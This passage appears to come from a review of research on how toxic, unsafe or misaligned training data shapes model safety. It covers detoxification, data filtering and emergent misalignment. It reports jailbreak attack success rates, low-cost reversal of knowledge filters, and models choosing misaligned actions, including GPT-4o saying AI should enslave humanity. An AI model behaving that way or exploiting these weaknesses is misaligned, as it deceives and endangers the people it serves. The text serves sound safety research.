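E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Entanglement is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

For example, three features in a flat plane can be spread evenly at 0°, 60° and 120°. Each then has an entanglement of 0.5. If they are at 0°, 80° and 100° instead, the first has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two are closer together and each have 0.94.

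Entanglement matters for steering because pushing activations along one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it. Subtracting 10 units of toxicity shifts another feature by 5 units if the overlap is 0.5, but by less than 2 if the overlap is 0.17. A developer can therefore steer a well-separated concept more strongly before damaging the model's other abilities.

With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't fall below

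√[(N − M)/((N − 1)M)].

Li and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects entanglement by training a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with four-dimensional activations. Its training data came from three random processes, each cycling through four states. They counted 12 features in this data, so the minimum possible entanglement was 0.43. They varied how much data one process contributed and repeated each setting with ten seeds. When the process was rare, its features were unusually entangled. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

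By analogy, toxicity may be so rare in a filtered corpus that the model represents it along the same direction as more common, unrelated features. Adding toxic text would separate toxicity from those features and make it easier to remove from the model.

The argument explains why some toxic text might help, but not why more than 10% would be too much, since entanglement in the tiny model simply approached the average. It also gives little reason to expect the best fraction to be the same at every scale. When there are many more features than dimensions, the minimum overlap is close to 1/√M, so a model with four times as many dimensions could have half the overlap. A larger model might therefore need less toxic text to separate the concept, or none beyond what an unfiltered crawl contains.

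Li and colleagues checked the idea in the language models by testing how well linear classifiers could detect toxicity from the activations. They trained one classifier on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, using texts that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval), and more heads were especially accurate. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect, but a direction that is good for detecting toxicity can still overlap with other concepts. The comparison also covers only the two extreme doses, so it can't explain why a dose in between would be best.

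### Steering the models

To steer the models, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They then had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the continuations, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

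Without steering, toxicity rose with the dose up to 20%. With steering, at all three strengths, it fell until the dose reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, and the last column gives their loss on ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxigen: clean, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean, 10% | Loss: clean, 10% |
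|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40, 49.50 | 31.15, 46.08 | 2.60, 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30, 16.25 | 24.83, 20.09 | 2.63, 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31, 8.19 | 20.41, 14.28 | 2.72, 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82, 2.63 | 13.33, 7.11 | 2.88, 3.23 |

Comparing models within a row makes the 10% model look too good, because medium and strong steering damaged its predictions more, and very low toxicity is less impressive in a model that writes much worse. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half.

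Comparing the models at nearly equal loss is fairer. On Toxigen, the clean model with strong steering scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88, while the 10% model with medium steering scored 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, a large advantage for the toxic data. On Real Toxicity Prompts, however, the same two settings scored 13.33 and 14.28, slightly in favour of the clean model. With weak steering, the 10% model did better on both tests. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it scored 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 20.41 at a loss of 2.72.

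The extra damage also fits poorly with the entanglement argument, which predicts that steering a better-separated concept disturbs the rest of the model less. The damage may arise because the same nominal strength pushes the 10% model further. At equal loss, the Toxigen comparison fits the argument, but the Real Toxicity Prompts comparison doesn't.

A plain instruction to be respectful avoided the problem, since both models then had a loss of 2.62. With the instruction, the clean model scored 32.12 on Toxigen and 31.00 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the 10% model scored 29.07 and 24.84. The benefit was smaller than under steering, but on both tests the toxic data raised toxicity without the instruction and lowered it with the instruction.

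Li and colleagues also tried labelling the training text, using both methods from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. The method that did better on Toxigen scored 18.99 there and 30.09 on Real Toxicity Prompts, with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering did better on all three measures.

### Does the optimum survive other methods?

Li and colleagues also detoxified the models by changing their weights, using either ordinary fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives toxicity on Toxigen and then on Real Toxicity Prompts.

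| Dose of 4chan posts | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27, 28.00 | 38.86, 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40, 26.21 | 33.91, 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62, 25.78 | 27.45, 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45, 25.81 | 26.88, 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20, 26.39 | 29.34, 15.97 |

The DPO results are probably the paper's best evidence that toxic data can help. At a 10% dose of toxic data, toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half that of the clean model, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. The benefit also doesn't depend on steering, so it could matter to a developer who publishes a model's weights. However, Li and colleagues didn't test whether it survives further fine-tuning.

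The exact optimum is much less certain. With both methods, the best dose was 15% on Toxigen and 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts, and the two doses never differed by more than 0.6 points. After fine-tuning, even the gap between the best dose and none was under 3 points. With two seeds per dose, the order of two such close values could easily be due to chance. Toxicity appears to be low across a broad range around 10% to 15%, and Li and colleagues say developers should determine the figure empirically.

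Evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is weaker still. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and on 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the standard error of that 7.5-point gap is

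√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points, so the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. These are also the settings in which the 10% model had the much higher loss. A model that predicts text badly may fail to give a harmful answer because it fails to give a coherent one.

The toxic posts did little damage to general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52% at every dose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% at the 20% dose, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Li and colleagues compared those models after equal amounts of training, so the small rise wasn't due to extra tokens.

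The experiment lacks a useful control, a model trained with the same amount of polite forum discussion. Posts on 4chan are more toxic than C4 pages, but they are also more conversational and informal, and many of the texts used to test for toxicity share that style. Without the control, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the toxicity and how much from the style. The reversal may also be specific to language models or to toxic text, since Friedrich and colleagues found that, even after fine-tuning, image generators produced more unsafe output when they had been trained on more unsafe data.

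### Accounts of misaligned AI

Web text also contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown, in fiction, news and AI safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on these accounts makes a model more likely to choose misaligned behaviour.

Tice and colleagues compared four main versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, a final phase on longer and better documents. The baseline used unfiltered web text. For the filtered version, they removed the 9.3% of pretraining data that matched a list of terms related to AI and filled the gap by repeating other documents. The other two versions kept all the web text and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots.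 The AI in these documents took a misaligned action in one version and an aligned action in the other.

The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after the same post-training, which combined fine-tuning with DPO. It also includes two versions in which the accounts of misaligned AI came only late in training.

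| Pretraining text | Before: matched, held-out | After: matched, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7, 39.6 | 34.9, 29.2 |
| AI-related text removed | 30.9, 21.7 | 30.8, 24.6 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2, 5.9 | 13.2, 9.6 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8, 40.1 | 26.9, 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67.2, 59.8 | 44.6, 37.9 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 73.5, 67.9 | 45.7, 39.0 |

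Before post-training, the models' choices shifted toward the AI behavior described in their pretraining text. The baseline rate of misaligned choices on the matched questions was 45%. Accounts of misaligned AI raised it to 51%, filtering lowered it to 31%, and accounts of aligned AI lowered it to 9%.

After post-training, the model with accounts of misaligned AI added throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues link this to the finding of Li and colleagues, in which undesirable text also made the pretrained model worse but the finished model better. A similar mechanism is plausible. The synthetic documents explained why the AI rejected the other option, so the model may have learned to tell the two kinds of action apart, which would give post-training a clearer behaviour to discourage.

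But the support is only partial, because the models with late additions don't fit this account well. The version with midtraining additions got the same 500 million synthetic tokens at that stage as the version with additions throughout, which had also received 5 billion earlier. If the earlier text helped only by making post-training more effective, the two should have differed mainly after post-training, but they already differed by 16 points before it. Tice and colleagues also found that misaligned choices dropped early in midtraining in the model with additions throughout, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. They have no clear explanation for this.

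On matched questions, post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 23 to 28 points in the three models pretrained on accounts of misaligned AI, and by 10 points in the baseline. Two of the three still finished worse than the baseline because the extra reduction was smaller than their initial increase.

The baseline may also look worse than it is. Each question appeared with the choices in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, whatever its tendencies. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for the first option, which probably moved its score closer to 50%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

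Above all, a single dose can't show the shape of a curve. If 1% misalignment text helps the finished model, 0.1% might help as much, and 5% might help more or reverse the effect. The filtered model and the unfiltered baseline can't serve as extra points on the curve, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, and the synthetic documents were denser and more explicit than ordinary web pages. Ordering the models by how much text about misaligned AI they were trained on would put the worst score in the middle, with 30.8% for the filtered model, 34.9% for the unfiltered one and 26.9% for the misalignment-trained one.

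An overall dose also fails to capture when the model saw the documents, as the late additions show. In the version with text added at the very end, misalignment documents made up less than 0.1% of all training tokens but half of the last billion. That version was the most misaligned both before and after post-training.

A developer would have done better to add accounts of aligned AI. The finished model then made half as many misaligned choices as it did with accounts of misaligned AI. Adding the aligned accounts at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout: the model made misaligned choices on 15.2% of the matched questions, compared with 13.2%. Adding them lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, though without repeated seeds it is hard to tell how much of that was chance.

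### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked for a way to teach a model about harmful subjects without training it on the original text. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the milder ones to add context. For example, it turned a bare caption for a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They converted the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and then into short moral lessons.

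Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then instruction-tuned them all on data that included refusals. At that point the models looked about equally safe, complying with almost no harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

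| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All web text, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

A model pretrained on only the safest text was less safe than one pretrained with the harmful text left in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that some harmful text can be better than none. But Maini and colleagues compared only two amounts, and the 5-point gap is small enough that repeated pretraining runs would be needed to confirm it.

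Rewriting the pages helped more than keeping the originals, and adding refusals and moral lessons helped further. The benefit therefore seems to come from information about harmful subjects, and the original wording may contribute little. Similarly, wrong labels in image pretraining gave smaller gains than methods that left the labels correct. Keeping technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon may defeat the purpose, whatever form it takes.

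The full method lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 8.4%. It scatters a special tag through harmful passages during pretraining, then steers the finished model away from continuations in which the tag is likely to come next. Maini and colleagues tried placing the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of the positions in a passage, and 5% worked best. The amount of harmful text was held fixed, so this is an optimum for the density of the tag. Adding the tag only during later instruction tuning was much less effective, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

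### Larger and later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment at a larger scale with a full series of doses. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it varied timing instead of dose. It trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. Each model began with safe text only, then received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining* after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

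With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining, and the models that started the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the best start was around 20%. These results agree with the earlier evidence against removing all harmful subjects. Timing and amount varied together, since models that started later saw less safety material in total, but the models with more of it weren't always safer.

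Sam and colleagues also tested part of the argument about internal representations. A linear classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that received the safety material from the start, especially when it included tags. Those models were also the easiest to steer with the tags. The classifier result fits the idea that exposure sharpens the concept. But with ordinary generation, when the safety material was introduced made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted the same kind of automated jailbreak that Li and colleagues used. A cleaner internal distinction between safe and harmful text isn't enough to protect a model unless something uses that distinction.

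In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give more direct evidence that pretraining text changes how later training works. They made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, while another got ordinary web text. All six then went through identical fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds.

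After fine-tuning, the copy that had seen the harmful scenarios refused no more harmful requests than the web-text copy. The second stage of post-training, DPO on general preference data, then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy but by only 24.0 in the other. Li and colleagues also found small differences between doses after fine-tuning and large ones after DPO.

The protection appeared only when the harmful scenarios came last in pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues found that late accounts of misaligned AI left the finished model worse than the baseline. The experiments measured different behaviours, but a difference in the text may also matter. Lu and colleagues' material included criticism of each unsafe answer, while the accounts of misaligned AI explained why the AI had chosen to misbehave.

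## Unsafe images and hazardous knowledge

Filtering out unsafe pictures made an image generator safer. Removing text about dangerous biology left a language model without much of that knowledge, even after attempts to restore it. Both results favour less bad data, whereas training on toxic forum posts made a language model easier to detoxify. The image result may differ from the forum result only because the image generators had no safety training. The biology result probably reflects a real difference between what a model knows and how it tends to behave.

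### One image generator at four doses

Friedrich and colleagues trained text-to-image models with 1.2 billion parameters on versions of a dataset of 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard marked 96,000 of the pictures, or 1.2%, as unsafe, in nine categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed the unsafe pictures to lower that share to 0% and duplicated them to raise it to 5% and 9.6%. Each model generated a picture for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning designed to elicit unsafe content. The table gives the share of generated pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

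| Dose of unsafe images | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Overall, every increase in dose made the outputs less safe. Three other safety classifiers gave rates that differed from LlavaGuard's by up to a factor of two, but they showed the same pattern. All of the measured increase came from adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, each of these models produced 5 to 12 unsafe images out of 1,000, so the test could have missed a change of a few tenths of a percentage point.

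The curve is steepest near zero. Friedrich and colleagues summarised it as

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16),

where p is the dose in per cent. On this curve, half of the possible harm has already happened at 1.2%, the dose in the original corpus. The formula has four fitted numbers and the experiment had only four different doses, so the close fit doesn't confirm the shape in between.

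A small benefit below 1.2% is still possible, but an extra model trained at 0.6% makes it less likely. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, its unsafe rate was 18.4%, compared with 15.6% at 0% and 20.0% at 1.2%.

The difference between 0% and 1.2% was also consistent across training runs. With five seeds at each dose, the clean models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe outputs, and the 1.2% models between 21.6% and 22.0%. The published grid of results may contain a copying error, since its first row repeats its first column at both doses, but a second set of runs showed a similar gap. The 5% model had only one seed, so the 0.9-point difference between 5% and 9.6% could be chance.

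As the dose rose from 0% to 9.6%, nudity went from 2.7% to 5.1% of all outputs and violence from 5.0% to 7.1%. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% of outputs. Hateful pictures fell from 57 out of 10,000 at a dose of 0% to 45 at 1.2%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality. FID on ordinary captions was 28.1 for the clean model and between 27.7 and 28.0 at the other doses, and scores for prompt matching and human preference barely changed.

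### Share, count and exposure

A corpus with a higher dose of unsafe images usually also contains more of them in total. To find out whether the dose or the total matters, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model on smaller corpora.

| Images in corpus | Unsafe images | Dose | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
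| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

When the training data included 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe with a corpus of 8 million images and 26.2% with a corpus of 1 million. With the share of unsafe images fixed at 1.2%, increasing their number from 12,100 to 96,000 made no significant difference. The share therefore predicts unsafe outputs much better than the number does. The smallest corpus did worse than its share of unsafe images would suggest, perhaps because it had too little variety.

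A third possibility is how often each unsafe picture appeared in training. Every run used 25.6 million images (100,000 steps of 256), so it went through the largest corpora about three times and the 1-million-image corpora about 26 times. Each of the 96,000 unsafe pictures therefore appeared roughly eight times as often when training on the smaller corpus.

To separate the effect of exposure from that of the share of unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0.6% model for another 100,000 steps. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share to 1.2% without the extra steps raised the rate by 1.6 points. The longer run used only one seed, but its rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every later check.

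For a developer with a fixed training budget, adding safe images should therefore work about as well as deleting some of the unsafe ones.

### Unsafe outputs from safe data

Removing every picture that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe worked best, but the generator's unsafe rate was still 16.6%. Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed explain only a small part of this, because the rate was still 13.6% when Friedrich and colleagues kept just the pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate was higher, at 23.1%, when they trained on 1.5 million real web images that had passed the LlavaGuard filter.

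The text encoder, a separate pretrained network that converts the prompt into numbers for the generator, had a larger effect. Replacing the usual encoder with SafeCLIP, which its developers trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%. CLIP without that safety training gave 14.7%, so most of the improvement came from the safety training rather than from switching encoders.

Much of the remainder probably comes from combining harmless parts. A generator that can draw a person, a knife and a red puddle can put them in one picture even if its training data contained no stabbings. Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture also depends partly on chance. When the researchers generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts with the clean model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did.

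Later training can also undo much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe according to the four classifiers. The clean model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 1.2% model's rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, so the clean model's advantage shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. This probably happened because the models became better at drawing whatever a prompt asked for, including unsafe things. The order of the four doses by unsafe rate didn't change.

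### Would safety training reverse the order?

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding of Li and colleagues that a language model can benefit from toxic text. Friedrich and colleagues measured their generators without any training or steering against unsafe pictures. The fine-tuning on attractive pictures doesn't count as such training, because nothing in it discouraged unsafe output. Without steering, toxicity also rose with the dose in the language models, up to 20%.

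The models with the SafeCLIP encoder come closer to a test, and their unsafe rate was still lower at 0% (9.6%) than at 1.2% (13.0%). This is some evidence against a reversal, but not strong evidence, because SafeCLIP weakens the request before it reaches the generator. It therefore doesn't use the clearer internal representation that Li and colleagues give as the explanation for their result.

Safety training would have to work only slightly better on the contaminated models to make them safer than the clean model. Black Forest Labs (2026), which develops the FLUX image models, reports that targeted post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. Suppose such training removed 80% of the clean model's unsafe outputs, so that 3.3% of its outputs were still unsafe. To end up safer than that, the 1.2% model would need the same training to remove more than 84% of its unsafe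 outputs, and the 9.6% model would need it to remove more than 87%.

To settle the matter, researchers could give the same safety treatment to generators trained at each dose. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers, so the pretraining is already done for four doses. One treatment could be the steering method that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues proposed in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, adapted to this generator. Another could be preference training like the DPO that Li and colleagues used. The generators have to be compared at equal image quality, just as the language models have to be compared at equal loss. The researchers should then fine-tune the treated models on harmless pictures and measure them again.

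If the treated models were safest at a dose above zero, the toxic-text result would extend to images. If a dose of zero remained safest under several treatments, the benefit would seem specific to language models, or to how Li and colleagues trained and tested theirs.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep certain knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Their strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase of training. A milder filter passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier rejected, which made up 4.96% of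 documents in the final phase. They replaced the removed documents with others so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Even the filtering that required the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

These shares overstate how much of the text was hazardous, because the list also matched a lot of ordinary text on biology and medicine. With a more lenient setting, the classifier removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

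The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never saw the options together, and its answer was the option it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

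| Filter | Options shown | Options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then milder in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Milder throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. With the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly reduced general ability, and the small gains under milder filtering could be due to chance.

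O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. Harmless fine-tuning had made the image generators less safe, probably because drawing an unsafe picture mostly takes general skill, which fine-tuning can improve without supplying missing scientific facts.

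The protection has limits. The filtered models could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. Someone who has suitable text can also restore the knowledge cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing this filter at under $100. They also found that modest fine-tuning undid filtering in specialised biological models. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

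The researchers also had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with either subtle or glaring errors, then added these versions to the final phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but often raised the models' scores on others. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject without teaching them consistent false beliefs. Leaving the subject out of the training data worked at least as well as adding false papers about it.

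### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one hazardous paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology intact, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier judged each token in context, so "virus" could count as medical in one article and not in another about computers. The training loss then became

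loss = −Σ m_t log p(token t | earlier tokens),

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model could still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaced each medical token, so that the model never saw it.

When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document removal did.

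Flipping labels at random weakened Rathi and Radford's filter considerably, and the first few errors did the most damage. The unsafe-image curve has a similar shape, though the comparison is loose because flipped labels also removed harmless tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text than necessary, which harms large models less than small ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to a few parameters and deleting those, a method that depends less on accurate labels.

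The removed text can still be useful as an example of what a model should not learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. A model of about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. Together, the filtering and the reversed steps raised the loss on general text by only 0.01.

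That 0.10 million is far fewer than the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured how well those models predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured how often theirs answered specialised questions correctly. A model can probably learn a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts, so how durable a filter seems depends on the test.

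### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology when it had often failed for toxicity. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never trains on those documents can't easily produce it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special information, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. It may also need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it.

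They checked this on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which was trained without the harmful text. Fine-tuning made the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as the unfiltered one. Prompts that contained examples of compliance worked better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. This fits the explanation, although the models were much smaller than those in the biology experiment and differed in other ways.

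A model doesn't always need exposure to a subject to learn to recognize it. Rathi and Radford replaced medical tokens in the training data with placeholders, then gave the filtered and unfiltered models identical refusal training. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. Removing whole documents worked badly, since the model then refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

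Their explanation is that medical words are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so it can learn to refuse text that contains unfamiliar words. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. Unfamiliarity is also a crude signal. The filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily permit one and forbid the other.

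Unsafe pictures seem to involve both knowledge and behaviour. Friedrich and colleagues point out that nudity requires specific visual knowledge, while whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. They recommend filtering heavily for nudity and relying on other safeguards for humiliating scenes. Nudity responded more strongly to the dose, which supports this, but hateful pictures were too rare for a good comparison.

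### A mixed case: fraud

Text about fraud also involves both. Some of it is precise and rare, such as a working method for getting past a particular bank's identity checks. The biology results suggest that removing such documents would leave a gap in the model's knowledge that a user couldn't easily fill by rewording the request.

Most fraud doesn't need information like that. A model that can write business letters can also write a message impersonating a bank, because such a message consists of ordinary polite sentences. If a model complies with a request for help with dangerous biology but lacks the knowledge, its answer is likely to be useless. Compliance is nearly all that a fake bank message requires, so protection depends on the model detecting that the request is fraudulent and refusing it.

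Removing all text about fraud would therefore be a poor safeguard. It would remove the bank warnings, news stories and court reports that describe how scams work, but the model could still write a scam message. It would probably also be worse at warning someone who had received one. The vocabulary of a request would not reveal its purpose either, since words like "account" and "urgent" are common. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the concern is how the model behaves, but they still consider it safer than relying on current post-training methods.

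A more sensible policy would remove the specific methods and keep the descriptions, perhaps rewritten with context as in *Safety Pretraining*. This is an inference from other subjects, since none of these experiments covered fraud. A direct test would compare models trained on all fraud text, on none, and on everything except specific methods. After giving each model the same refusal training, researchers would measure how often it writes a convincing scam and how often it recognises one. If the distinction holds, the model trained without fraud text should write scams about as well as the unfiltered model but recognise fewer. If its scams were clearly worse, fraud would be more like biology, and heavy filtering would make sense.

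## Bad answers in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a chat model on a few thousand bad answers about one subject can make it behave badly on other subjects. Standard tests detect this only when a large share of the answers are bad, but tests that resemble the training data can detect it when 5% are bad. In some experiments, the harm peaked at an intermediate share of bad answers, so replacing some of the bad answers with good ones made the model worse.

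### From insecure code to bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Nature Asia reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

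The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from the original research in which the answers were the same, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the standard questions. The bad behaviour seems to depend on what kind of assistant would give such an answer unasked.

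Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. One, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

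One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because that lowers the training loss, and the model also picks up those characters' other habits.

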